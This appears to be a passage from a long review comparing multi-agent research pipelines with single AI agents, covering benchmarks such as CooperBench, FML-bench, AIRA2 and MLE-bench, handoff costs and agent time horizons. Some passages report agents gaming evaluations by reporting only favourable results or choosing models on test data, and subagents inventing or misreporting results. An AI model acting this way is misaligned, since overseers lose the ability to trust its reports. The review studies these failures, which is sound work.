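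In the team with a lead, the other member typically finished after 2 minutes 12 seconds, 57% of the time one agent needed for both features. The team would have been done then if merging had taken no time, but the lead worked for about another 2 minutes 12 seconds, fitting the member's changes into its own and rerunning the tests.

Dividing each arrangement's median time by its success rate gives a rough time per solved task of 6.6 to 7.1 minutes for all four, so using two agents saved almost no time. The single agent ran on a busier machine, so its true time was probably a little shorter.

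Structure still clearly helped the team with a lead. In smaller trials of about 50 tasks, removing the shared notes cut the success rate from 62% to 33%. Without a lead, a third of the pairs ended up with identical code because each agent had copied the other's work, and one of the two features was missing.

A sensible manager would probably give two overlapping features to one programmer, so these tasks are harder for teams than most software work. But they may represent AI research fairly well, since a change to the training data often affects the best learning rate.

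### Loud and quiet failures

The tasks in these tests are short. CooperBench tasks take about four minutes, and the single agents in Kim and colleagues' test needed about seven turns. Writing a brief takes up a smaller share of a three-hour task, which is a reason to expect smaller percentage losses in research, but longer work also leaves more to hand over. None of the tests includes anything like an eight-hour training run, so they can't measure what happens when a misunderstanding is discovered only at the end of one.

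The CooperBench rerun suggests that most failures of the team with a lead would be easy to detect. In 87% of them, the combined code did not run at all, which a laboratory would notice within minutes of trying to start an experiment. In the other 13%, the code ran but gave wrong results. Since the team failed 39% of its tasks, these less obvious failures made up about 5% of all attempts.

Suppose a failure that someone notices takes half an hour to repair, and one that nobody notices wastes the whole eight-hour run. At these rates, failures would add an average of about 34 minutes to each attempt. If nobody noticed any of them, they would add just over three hours. So the success rates in these tests are a weaker guide to the pace of research than the share of failures that nobody notices.

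That share is probably higher in research than in software. Khatua and colleagues wrote tests for every feature in advance and hid them from the agents, so they always caught wrong results. A laboratory running a new experiment has no such tests. If two services hold back different examples for testing, the model will be trained on some of its test examples, and the run will finish normally with a misleadingly high score.

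## Pipelines and single agents compared on AI research tasks

Several groups have compared research systems on tasks where an agent can learn whether an idea works only by training a model and scoring it. Most studied how an agent should search for good ideas, and few set out to measure what is lost by dividing the work. Their results still help us compare pipelines with single agents if we account for other differences between the systems.

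### How the systems work

The best-known early pipeline is the 2024 version of The AI Scientist. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a linear chain of agents that produced ideas, ran experiments, wrote a paper and reviewed it. Its successor replaced the chain with a search over many solutions. Agent Laboratory uses specialised agents in three phases, literature review, experiments and report writing, and a person can guide them. Analemma's Fully Automated Research System (FARS) is a closed pipeline that produced more than 100 papers at a reported cost of $104,000.

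Other systems search over many solutions at once. In *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), an orchestrator keeps a population of candidate solutions and their scores. When one of the eight workers is free, the orchestrator picks an earlier solution, favouring the highest-ranked, and assigns the worker to improve it or combine it with another. Each worker is an agent with its own processor that inspects the data, runs small trials and fixes its own bugs until it has something to submit. The orchestrator then scores the result and stores it in a database. The workers communicate only through this database. Each worker handles its attempt from start to finish, so the workers are parallel copies of one another.

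MARS, which Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *MARS*, built at Google, also divides each attempt. One agent writes a plan in words, another splits the plan into code modules, and a third writes and tests the modules. Further agents compare each result with the best one so far and write down what made the difference. MARS also rewards short experiments. If *G* is a solution's score relative to the others, *t* its running time and *L* the time limit, the reward is

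*G* × (*t*/*L*)^−0.07.

Of two equally good solutions, one that runs for an hour therefore earns about 10% more than one that runs for four hours.

Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, is much simpler. A single agent repeatedly edits a training script and keeps only the changes that improve the score. The system automates coding and experiments but not paper writing.

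*MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model to do the whole job of machine learning engineering. The model itself decides when to analyse, revise, run or go back to an earlier version. It is trained first on successful demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning. All the decisions between one experimental result and the next share a reward, which runs from −1 for a crash the model caused to about 2 for a result worth a gold medal. The model can therefore learn from each experiment without waiting for a twelve-hour project to end. This reduces the feedback delay that makes it hard to train agents on whole research programmes, but it works only where every experiment produces a score.

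### Training one model for the whole job

Du and colleagues tested MLExpert on MLE-bench, a set of past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. They had trained it on other competitions and on tasks drawn from scientific papers, excluding any that overlapped with the test. On a subset of 22 competitions, training raised the share in which the model won a medal from 37.9% to 72.7%, with the harness unchanged. In another harness, Claude Code, the share rose from 42.4% to 69.7%.

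This supports Ngo's view that systems can learn to organise their own work. But Du and colleagues did not train a pipeline in the same way, so we can't tell whether an integrated agent gains more from such training than a set of services would. MLExpert also has a helper that analyses data separately and returns only a summary, and the training included examples of the helper's work. Yan complained that nobody had trained models to write useful messages to one another, and Du and colleagues did some of that training.

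Their results also show how much the harness can affect performance. MiniMax M3 won medals in 68.2% of competitions in the MLExpert harness but 54.5% in Codex, OpenAI's harness. GLM-5.3's rate rose from 72.7% in MLExpert to 77.3% in Claude Code. If a comparison between a pipeline and an integrated agent also changes the harness, that change could easily produce a gap of this size unrelated to handoffs.

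### Same tools, different strategies

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) removed those differences. Six research agents each attempted 18 machine learning tasks three times, for 324 runs in all. In each task, the agent started from a published method and had to improve it. All the agents used the same model (GPT-5.4), code editor and system for running experiments, and had 100 experiments per attempt.

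Each run's score was its improvement as a fraction of the metric's full range, so raising accuracy from 70% to 80% scores 0.10. The second version of The AI Scientist, which uses a four-stage tree search and a running journal, came first with an average of 0.193. Autoresearch, the simplest system, scored 0.192. The other four scored between 0.132 and 0.178, with the most theoretically principled search last, so complexity alone evidently did not bring strong results.

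The 2024 version of The AI Scientist scored only 0.132. It drew up a batch of ideas at the start and tested each one separately, so no result could influence the next idea. That is a plausible reason for its low score, but the evidence is thin because two of the 18 tasks account for about 70% of the gap between the two versions.

Zou and colleagues attribute the near-tie at the top to differences between tasks. Autoresearch did best on tasks where small changes often helped, and came sixth on those where most changes failed. They then built an agent that starts like autoresearch and branches out when progress stalls, and it scored 0.208. They tested it on the same 18 tasks they had drawn the idea from, so it still needs testing on new ones.

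The benchmark is less useful for comparing speed because it limits the number of experiments but not the time an agent spends thinking between them. It also wouldn't penalize a pipeline for the extra time spent on handoffs. Zou and colleagues did record total time, and the tree search took an average of 32.5 hours, about 10% longer than the 29.4 hours autoresearch took to reach the same score. Some of the difference may be because the tree search proposed models that train more slowly.

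### Removing one part at a time

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested AIRA2 by removing its parts one by one, using the same model throughout. They scored each version by its average percentile rank over 30 Kaggle competitions, which is roughly the percentage of human competitors it would have beaten.

| Version of AIRA2 | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, eight workers | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
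| Four workers | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| One worker | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Eight workers that share no results | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Fixed prompts in place of agents | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| Agents score their own work | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

Eight workers running for three hours scored slightly higher than one worker running for a day (59.9 against 56.8) on the same total processor time, so working in parallel saved 21 hours. This worked only because the workers shared results. Eight workers that each started afresh every time levelled off at about the same score as a single worker. Sharing took little effort, since a worker needs only an earlier solution and a few facts about it.

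The gains from adding workers shrink quickly. Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula for the rank *P* that *N* workers reach after *t* hours:

*P* = 100 × *g*/(*g* + 1), where *g* = 0.973 × log(2.631*t* + 1) × log(4.854*N* + 1).

With logarithms to base 10, the formula gives a rank of about 57 after a day for one worker, 74 for eight and 77 for sixteen. The figure for sixteen is an extrapolation, because the tests used at most eight workers.

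The version with fixed prompts comes closest to a pipeline. Each call to the model gets one turn, does one fixed task, such as improving a solution, and passes its code, output and error messages to the next call. The full system's agents can look at an error and try again within the same attempt. The gap between the two versions narrowed from 5.5 points at three hours to 2.3 at 72 hours.

A small gap in rank can mean a large difference in time, because progress slows. The fixed prompts reached a rank of 68.6 after 24 hours. Interpolating between the full system's scores on a logarithmic time scale suggests that it reached that rank after about 14 hours and matched the fixed prompts' 72-hour result after about 40. The more fragmented version therefore took about 1.8 times as long. This estimate is very rough, since each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and some of the full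 system's advantage may come from the extra reasoning an agent does over several turns rather than from avoiding handoffs.

AIRA2 also separates the workers from the scoring, which clearly helped. The orchestrator scores their solutions, and the workers cannot see the answers in the scoring data. A version whose agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores trailed the full system by 15 points at 24 hours and nearly 20 at 72 (the paper's text gives slightly smaller gaps, 13.0 and 18.4). Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute this to noise, because a mediocre solution can get a lucky score and the search then builds on it.

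Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, found a worse problem in a pilot study. Agents gamed the evaluation on 5 of 12 scientific tasks, for instance by reporting only favourable results or using the test data to choose a model. The researchers then repaired the tasks, hid the test data, and gave scoring and auditing to two separate agents. In the main study, the auditors flagged no run. The repairs may have helped as much as the separation did, but both studies suggest that the agent doing the research should not score its own work.

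### Splitting an attempt among specialists

AIRA2 gives each attempt to one worker, so its tests provide little evidence about dividing an attempt among roles. MARS does divide attempts, and Chen and colleagues report that its success rate on the 22 competitions fell when they removed the modular step. But removing it also changed the code, with the best solutions averaging 1,104 lines in about seven files with modules and 475 lines in one file without them. A single agent could also write well-organised code, so the drop may not be due to losing the division of roles.

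MARS also competed against two other search systems on all 75 competitions, each with the same model, machine and 24 hours. With Gemini 3 Pro, MARS won medals in 56.0% of them, compared with 37.8% for AIRA-dojo, the predecessor of AIRA2, and 32.4% for AIDE. This is probably the strongest result for any system here that divides each attempt among specialists. However, MARS also differed from its rivals in its search method and memory, and removing the memory drastically reduced its performance. With the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, MARS cost $60.50 a run against $39 for AIRA-dojo, though a four-hour version that cost $9.60 still won slightly more medals than its rivals did in a day.

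In *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning*, Sergazinov, Chistyakov and colleagues (2026) divided the work between an agent and an ordinary search algorithm. They began with an autoresearch loop, in which Claude Code improved a simple neural network for tabular data. On four datasets, with 50 trials each, the loop finished 0.1% behind a classical algorithm that only adjusted the network's standard settings. Running the agent cost $20 to $50 per dataset.

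Next, the agent wrote alternative versions of each part of the network, such as the data preparation or the training method, without seeing any of the datasets. A classical algorithm then searched over the combinations. Given 50 trials each, this arrangement did 1.3% better than the classical algorithm had done with the standard settings. The agent cost about $10 for the network, regardless of the number of datasets.

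Sergazinov and colleagues give three explanations for the loop's poor result. Few ideas work across many tabular datasets, so it helps to try many different ones, but the loop settled on a narrow set. It also searched inefficiently, changing one thing at a time without a model of how the settings affect the score, whereas classical algorithms are particularly good at tuning numbers such as the learning rate. Finally, the loop had to start again on every dataset, which explains its cost but not its score.

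The study did not test these explanations separately, but its results offer some support for the need for variety. No two of the 18 datasets the researchers examined had the same winning combination, and performance rose steadily as they added candidates. For the simple network, the agent wrote 67 alternatives across five parts, which allows more than 200,000 combinations even if some suit only certain data. An agent that tests one edit at a time can't try many of them.

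The split suited the task because people had fixed the interface, as in architecture search. They divided each model into parts by hand, and the agent supplied code for each part. Across all 45 datasets, the wider choice of parts improved results by an average of 0.6%. It did little for a model whose settings experts had already tuned well, and made that model slightly worse on some classification tasks.

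### Papers from single agents and from a pipeline

Zhang and colleagues came closest to comparing a whole pipeline with integrated agents. They tested Codex (running GPT-5.4), Kimi Code (K2.5) and Claude Code (Opus 4.6) on 13 computer science topics. Each agent received a topic and brief guidelines, then carried out the research alone, from the idea to the finished paper. With three attempts per topic, the agents produced 117 papers in total. An automated reviewer scored these and 102 papers from FARS on a scale from 0 to 10.

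| System | Structure | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | One agent | 5.45 |
| FARS | Pipeline | 5.06 |
| Codex | One agent | 4.93 |
| Kimi Code | One agent | 4.24 |

The single agents cost about $9 a paper, and FARS about $1,040. The systems used different models and budgets, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the pipeline's handoffs. The three single agents share a structure, but their scores differ by up to 1.21 points, three times the gap between Claude Code and FARS.

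The automated reviewer was also poor at telling strong papers from weak ones. On 200 human-written papers submitted to a leading conference, human reviewers scored the accepted papers 1.52 points higher than the rejected ones, while the automated reviewer scored them only 0.25 points higher. When Zhang and colleagues had agents check the 117 papers against the code and logs, average scores fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points. They did not check FARS this way. They judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference.

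Some of the single agents' failures resemble those usually blamed on handoffs. In 18% of Claude Code's papers, 21% of Codex's and 33% of Kimi Code's, the experiments did not match the plan, for instance because a planned comparison never ran. The same agent planned and ran the experiments, so no other agent had misread the plan. Kimi Code planned far more than it could carry out. The agents saved their ideas and plans in files between stages, so they may also have lost some context. If a pipeline had the same mismatch rates, not all of its mismatches should therefore count as coordination overhead.

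### Two unpublished questions

Most of these tasks come with a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the agents instead had to decide what would count as an answer. The researchers gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished conference papers and asked original authors to review the result. Since the findings were not yet public, the agents could not look them up.

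One question was how to control the personas of language models, and the other was how to detect when new data differs from the data a tabular model was trained on. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each for up to six days, with $3,000 for model use and additional money for processors. It could delegate work to subagents, and a separate reviewer read only the finished paper.

The agents did all the engineering themselves, except for one harness fault that people had to fix. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. Nine of the eleven collaborators who predicted the outcome expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, and criticised the choice of data, the weak experiments and the unclear writing. One called the step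 from a few failed signals to a general negative conclusion "a huge leap".

The agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the researchers' early ideas, but the agents discarded them after small tests and settled on weaker claims. On the personas question, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. On the other question, the agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction again. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

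Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The team repeated the data-detection question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw mostly the same failures, although that agent found a suitable real dataset. The team did not test the strongest models of the time and plans to repeat the work with newer ones.

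### Judgement or coordination?

Kirgis and colleagues' records contain some direct evidence on coordination. Subagents misreported or invented results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five. A fault in the harness also forced the agent to restart from its files and lose context 14 times in one project and five times in the other. Both projects produced poor papers, so the restarts probably did not decide the outcome.

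The main agent itself made the worst decisions. It misjudged what a small experiment could prove, when to stop exploring and whether a weak result was worth a paper, even though it could see far more of the project than any single service in a pipeline could have. This suggests that keeping a project under one agent is not enough to produce good research.

Some failures were partly failures of communication, however. Over a long project, the agents lost track of instructions, probably when the harness compressed their history, and both papers exceeded the page limit. The separate reviewer raised many of the objections that human experts later made, but it listed the serious ones among minor complaints, and the agent treated them all alike. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, and the reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. A separate reviewer,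 which looked like the best argument for splitting the work, helps little if the agent doing the research doesn't know what to do with the criticism.

Letting a service with a fresh context choose the direction might help, because it would not be committed to the failed approach. The agents could have started a subagent to do this but rarely did, so the idea remains untested.

Better instructions can supply some of the missing judgement. In Zhong and colleagues' study, agents had 12 hours to improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved an average improvement of 10.4%, almost entirely through standard engineering such as tuning the learning rate. When it was also given regular checklists and guidance on finding ideas and managing experiments, the improvement rose to 20.1%. Those tasks had scores, though, and when Kirgis and colleagues had a stronger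 model, Claude Fable 5, rewrite their harness for open-ended research, the changes helped little.

If judgement is the main weakness, the choice of experiments matters more than handoffs. In the hypothetical loop, a pipeline takes 17.5 hours and an integrated agent takes 15. If the pipeline chose worthwhile experiments 20% more often, its time per useful result would be equivalent to a 14.6-hour loop, slightly better than the integrated agent's.

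### What each comparison holds fixed

None of these studies compares a pipeline with an integrated agent while keeping everything else the same.

| Comparison | What stayed the same | What else changed | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues: six agents | Model, tools, number of experiments | Prompts and memory | Overall research strategy |
| Hambardzumyan and colleagues: agents or fixed prompts | Model, processors, search, scoring | Reasoning per attempt | Partly, the cost of fragmented attempts |
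| Hambardzumyan and colleagues: AIRA2 or outside systems | Competitions | Processors, and often the model | Nothing about structure |
| Chen and colleagues: with or without modules | The rest of the system | Length and layout of the code | Partly, the value of specialists |
| Sergazinov and colleagues: loop or split | Number of trials, starting model | Search method, access to the data | Partly, a split between ideas and search |
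| Zhang and colleagues: single agents or FARS | Automated reviewer | Model, budget, harness | Nothing about structure |
| Du and colleagues: before and after training | Harness, time limit | Nothing else | Training |
| Zhong and colleagues: with or without guidance | Model, time, processors | Nothing else | Instructions in the harness |

A direct test would compare four arrangements using the same model, tools and processors. The first would be an integrated agent. The second would be a pipeline of five services, each seeing only the note from the previous step. The third would be the same pipeline, with each service also given the full project record. The fourth would be a single agent that does every step but clears its memory after each one and continues from its own note.

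The ordinary pipeline and the agent that clears its memory lose the same context, so if the pipeline is slower, the cause must be something about using separate services, such as their prompts. If the pipeline matches the integrated agent once every service has the full record, lost information caused the difference between them.

The same outside evaluator should score all four arrangements, so that only the division of the work varies. The main measure should be the hours needed to reach a set score, including time spent thinking, writing notes and waiting. The researchers should also count the training runs repeated because of a misunderstanding, and compare short runs with long ones, since a hidden error wastes more time when a run takes eight hours.

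Such a test would be fairly large but feasible. If the standard deviation of the time to reach the target is about half the mean, which is a guess, an 80% chance of detecting a 17% difference between two arrangements would require about 136 runs of each. That is about eight runs on each of FML-bench's 18 tasks. At around 30 hours per run, each arrangement would take about 4,300 processor-hours. Detecting a 3% difference would take about 32 times as many runs.

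For open-ended research, the laboratory could give unpublished questions to all four arrangements and have the original authors review the papers without knowing which arrangement wrote each one. The reviewers' time would limit this test, since Kirgis and colleagues found that a thorough review takes days.

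## Whether more capable AI makes coordination cheaper

Drexler treats coordination as a task like any other, so he expects AI to get better at it. More capable models might write clearer briefs, keep more of a project in memory, or repair parts that do not fit together. They might also need less coordination, because an agent that can do more alone has less reason to share its work. The most useful experiments on this question change only the model and keep the division of work the same.

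### The same split with stronger models

Sun and colleagues gave two copies of a model half a puzzle each and compared their score with that of a single copy given the whole puzzle. They did this with eleven models, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5. For the weakest models, splitting the puzzle cut the single-copy score by about half, and this proportional loss fell steadily as capability rose. On puzzles that involve satisfying a set of constraints, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than one, as did two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

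This is the best evidence that more capable models lose less when work is split, but it is hard to extend to future models. Sun and colleagues fitted a formula that uses features of the conversation, such as its length and how much each copy disclosed, to predict the loss. When they left out one model and predicted its losses from the other ten, they could rank its tasks by size of loss but could not predict how large the losses would be.

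Kim and colleagues looked for a similar effect across their nine models and found none. More capable models scored higher in general, but they had no extra advantage in the arrangements that need the most coordination. The two regression terms that would have shown such an advantage were small and could easily have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.65 and *p* = 0.46). The test was fairly blunt because it used one efficiency figure for each kind of team, regardless of which model ran it.

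Other comparisons are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues ran three open models in identical teams, which succeeded 36.9%, 16.9% and 8.2% of the time on average, but the differences reflect both coordination and how well each model calculates on its own. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), larger open models did not consistently coordinate better than smaller ones, even within the same family.

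### Two requests for the same code

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests several of the possible remedies on more realistic work, using 155 pairs of programming requests. In 85 *contradictory* pairs, both requests change the same code in ways that clash if simply merged, although a careful programmer can satisfy both. In the other 70, *complementary* pairs, the two changes have to agree on an interface, such as whether a function returns a list or a dictionary.

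Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 85 of the 155 pairs, and three open models attempted all of them, each in two harnesses. The table shows how often the final code satisfied both requests.

| Arrangement | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open models, contradictory | Open models, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
| An orchestrator that delegates both | 58% | 77% | 46% | 59% |
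| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% | 60% | 71% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |
| Two agents at once, exchanging messages | 20% | 63% | 24% | 66% |
| Two agents at once, each with both requests | 56% | 83% | 48% | 71% |

Every model did much worse when agents worked at the same time, and better programming alone would probably not fix this. Mediratta and colleagues also let agents debug their code against the hidden tests, which should help about as much as making them better programmers. A single Opus agent with both requests and the tests solved 98% of the contradictory pairs, while two Opus agents working at the same time, each with the tests for its own request, solved 38%. In most failures on contradictory pairs, each agent's half passed its own tests but no way of combining the halves worked.

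Working in sequence did much better. This arrangement most resembles a pipeline handoff, because the second agent starts from the first agent's finished code. Compared with one agent, Opus lost about 13% of its successes on contradictory pairs and 10% on complementary ones, while the open models lost almost none. The pairs used between 4% fewer and 18% more tokens than a single agent.

A single handoff can therefore cause little difficulty with today's models. But reversing the order of the agents cut the open models' success on contradictory pairs from 60% to 46%. Finished code is also unusually easy to hand off because the next agent can run it, whereas an analysis of a training run gives the next service much less to check.

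### Clearer briefs and summaries

*Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a handoff that failed because of a bad summary. Several solvers worked on a mathematics problem in rounds, and one found the right answer, 55. The summarising agent reported only that the solvers disagreed. In the next round, the solver that had been right concluded that it had misread the problem and changed its answer to 28. A more capable model would probably have written a better summary.

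Better instructions can also prevent some of these losses. Sun and colleagues added four rules to the prompts, one against each kind of failure they had found in the agents' conversations. The rules recovered about 38% of the loss from splitting (95% interval 24% to 52%). Without the rule that an agent must recompute an answer before accepting it, the other three recovered only about 10%. The most useful rule therefore reduces errors by making the receiver redo some of the work, which takes time.

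Giving each agent a complete brief has a similar drawback. When Mediratta and colleagues gave two Opus agents both requests and told them to solve the problems together, the pair did almost as well as one agent. But when the requests contradicted each other, the pair used 2.7 times as many tokens, probably because each agent had to understand the whole job. If a service needs a brief that covers the whole project, the laboratory may as well let it do more of the project.

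### Longer memory and shared records

A longer context window should let a service read more of the earlier work. Opus 4.8 had a million-token context window in these tests, so running out of space was not why the two agents working at the same time failed.

Extra information sometimes made coordination worse. When the second agent in a sequence could see the history of earlier edits as well as the current code, it overwrote the first agent's work in 30% of handoffs, compared with 15% when it saw only the code. The transcripts suggest that agents compared the earlier edits with their own request, took them for failed attempts and replaced them. Without the history, agents sometimes treated the same code as existing behaviour and extended it. Giving every service in a research pipeline the full project record could cause the same problem, unless the record explains why each change was made.

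Agents also have to write things down for others to read. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tested whether agents would coordinate through a shared store without being told to. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4 did so in all 50 of their trials, and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 did in all 40 of its trials. But Claude Sonnet 5 did so in only 2 of 50, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none of 50. The models differed mainly in whether they wrote to the store, and less in whether they read it. The two Claude models also ran at different effort settings. Developers could probably train models to leave useful notes, but the habit does not seem to come automatically with general ability.

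A shared workspace alone may not help much either. *AgentRoom* (2026) describes one that keeps several coding agents' edits synchronised, but the improvement came from agents claiming files, announcing their progress and checking what the others were doing. Without those steps, several agents working at once did worse than one. These results rest mostly on an AI judge's ratings of the code.

### Copies of one model and better managers

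Sun and colleagues found that pairing copies of one model did not remove the coordination loss, even though their shared training might help them understand each other unusually well. But a strong partner helped a weak one. Two copies of the weak GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.35 on average and two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.93, while a mixed pair scored about 0.73. Upgrading one agent gave about two thirds of the gain from upgrading both. Sun and colleagues tried only three mixed pairings, and the strong partner may have done more of the reasoning.

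Kim and colleagues suggest that models might also communicate without words by sharing their internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it works. This would avoid the time and expense of writing and reading text. They did not test the idea, which resembles Drexler's proposal that services exchange lists of numbers. If one service passed on its complete internal state, the receiver would be in the same position as a single agent that had kept working. It would lose nothing but would also inherit the cluttered history that a fresh start is supposed to clear.

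Better orchestrators might also make coordination easier, but capability seems to matter more in the subagents. In Kim and colleagues' web-search tests, teams with strong subagents and a weak orchestrator beat teams with a strong orchestrator and weak subagents, for all three families of models.

The delegation results in Mediratta and colleagues' table are more encouraging. When it had to delegate everything, Opus 4.8 lost 6% of its successes on contradictory pairs, while the open models lost 23% on average. On complementary pairs, Opus lost 10% and the open models lost 18%. This fits the idea that stronger models delegate better, but Opus is only one model and was tested on a partly different set of tasks. On the tasks that all the models shared, the open models were better than Opus at solving contradictory pairs alone.

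Khatua and colleagues propose training that rewards agents for coordinating when each has only part of the information. This could help a lot, because most models have learned mainly from tasks they do alone. Du and colleagues have done a little of this training with their research agent and its helper, but they did not measure how much it improved the handoffs.

### Repairing work that does not fit

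Automatic repair would let agents work separately and have mismatches fixed afterwards. Mediratta and colleagues tried this on contradictory pairs, using a model built to resolve conflicts between two sets of edits. For Opus agents that were unaware of each other, the success rate was 14% with an ordinary software merge and only 16% with the repair model. For the open models, it rose from 9% to 19%. When the agents worked one after the other, the rates were 54% and 60%, respectively.

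*AECP* (2026) describes a way to catch mismatches earlier, by recording what each agent commits to and checking the agent's code against the record. This should help with the broken promises that Khatua and colleagues observed. But some of Mediratta and colleagues' agents agreed on a correct joint design, tried to follow it and still failed, sometimes because each left the merging to the other. A record of commitments would help there only if it also specified who would do the merging.

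### Faster handoffs in the fifteen-hour loop

Capability also affects how long handoffs take. Suppose better models do the thinking and coding in the invented loop ten times faster.

| | Thinking and coding | Training run | Handoffs | Total | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original loop | 7 h | 8 h | 2.5 h | 17.5 h | 17% |
| Work ten times faster, same handoffs | 0.7 h | 8 h | 2.5 h | 11.2 h | 29% |
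| Work and handoffs ten times faster | 0.7 h | 8 h | 0.25 h | 8.95 h | 3% |

Writing and reading a brief is the same kind of work as the rest of research, so it should get faster as research does, but the wait for a busy service may not get shorter. If ten minutes of each half-hour handoff is waiting and the other twenty minutes shrink to two, the five handoffs take an hour in total and the overhead is about 11%.

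Misunderstandings still waste time when handoffs are fast. If each handoff still succeeds 95% of the time and the laboratory discovers a failure only at the end of the loop, the pipeline in the last row needs about 11.6 hours per successful loop, 33% longer than the 8.7 hours an integrated agent would take. If each handoff succeeds 99% of the time, the difference falls to about 8%. Once handoffs are quick, a laboratory gains more from making them accurate than from making them quicker, because each mistake still wastes a training run, which takes as long as before.

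### Stronger agents gain less from help

Better models also gain less from working in teams. Gao and colleagues took three multi-agent systems built on an early version of ChatGPT and ran them on Gemini 2.0 Flash. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, a team of agents using the older model had solved 68.2% and a single agent 52.2%. With Gemini, the team solved 80.8% and the single agent 79.6%, so the team's lead fell from 16 percentage points to 1.2.

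The teams' advantage inevitably shrinks as scores approach 100%, but that does not explain the whole decline. The older team solved about a third of the problems that its single agent got wrong, and the newer team solved about 6% of them. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the teams also produced about 5.6 times as much text on MBPP as a single agent. Teams kept a consistent lead on AIME, a much harder mathematics competition, so they may still help on hard tasks. The older model's figures come from the original papers, and other details of the tests may have changed.

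The newer lead may not be real. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) reports on runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 in setups that should have performed the same. Depending on the run, one setup scored anywhere from 3 points below to 18 points above the other. Seven of ten recent multi-agent designs had reported gains smaller than this range. The range came from 100 customer-service tasks and would be narrower on a larger test, but confirming a gain of one or two points still takes many repeated runs.

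A single agent can also do the work of a team of agents. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) describes replacing a team with one agent that has a library of *skills*, stored instructions it calls up when needed. On tests of mathematics, coding and answering questions, the single agent was about as accurate as the teams, used 54% fewer tokens and finished in half the time on average. This is one of the few direct measurements of time, though the tasks take minutes at most. The approach is limited because the agent can confuse similar skills.

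Stronger models may also work best in smaller teams. When Kim and colleagues varied the number of agents from one to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer agents when they debated as equals, and it gained little from more than five under an orchestrator. Their rule that teams stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of tasks is consistent with this.

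### Fewer pieces, fewer handoffs

One reason to split a project is that no agent can work reliably for long enough to finish it. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures this limit with a *time horizon*, the length of task on which a model succeeds in 50% of attempts. Task length is the time a skilled person would take.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the horizon on software tasks rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. It has recently been doubling about every four months. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, which it said was near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks. The model's true horizon could therefore be much longer.

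If a project takes *H* hours and each agent can handle *h* hours of it, the project needs *H*/*h* pieces, rounded up, and one fewer handoff than pieces. A 40-hour project needs nine handoffs when split into 4-hour pieces but only two when split into 16-hour pieces.

| Length of each piece | Handoffs in a 40-hour project | Chance that all succeed, at 95% each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 9 | 63% |
| 8 hours | 4 | 81% |
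| 16 hours | 2 | 90% |
| 40 hours | 0 | 100% |

With nine handoffs, each would have to succeed 98.9% of the time to match the 90% in the third row. A laboratory can reach the same 90% either by using agents that work four times as long or by cutting misunderstandings by more than three quarters. An integrated agent that resets its memory would gain in much the same way.

Dividing the work into 16-hour pieces is optimistic, though, because a model with a 16-hour horizon fails half of such tasks. If failure were equally likely in every hour, the model would complete 80% of tasks that take about five hours. A laboratory that wanted that reliability on each piece would need eight pieces and seven handoffs. METR's tasks also differ from the open-ended research on which Kirgis and colleagues' agents did badly.

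If a skilled person would need seven hours for the thinking and coding in the hypothetical loop, that work is already within Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. An agent's limited endurance is then no longer a strong reason to split a single loop, though it is still a reason to split a programme of many loops. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow from 16 to 40 hours in a little over five months. Laboratories would probably respond by taking on longer projects, so they would still need handoffs, but between larger pieces of work.

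### Composed systems and the next model

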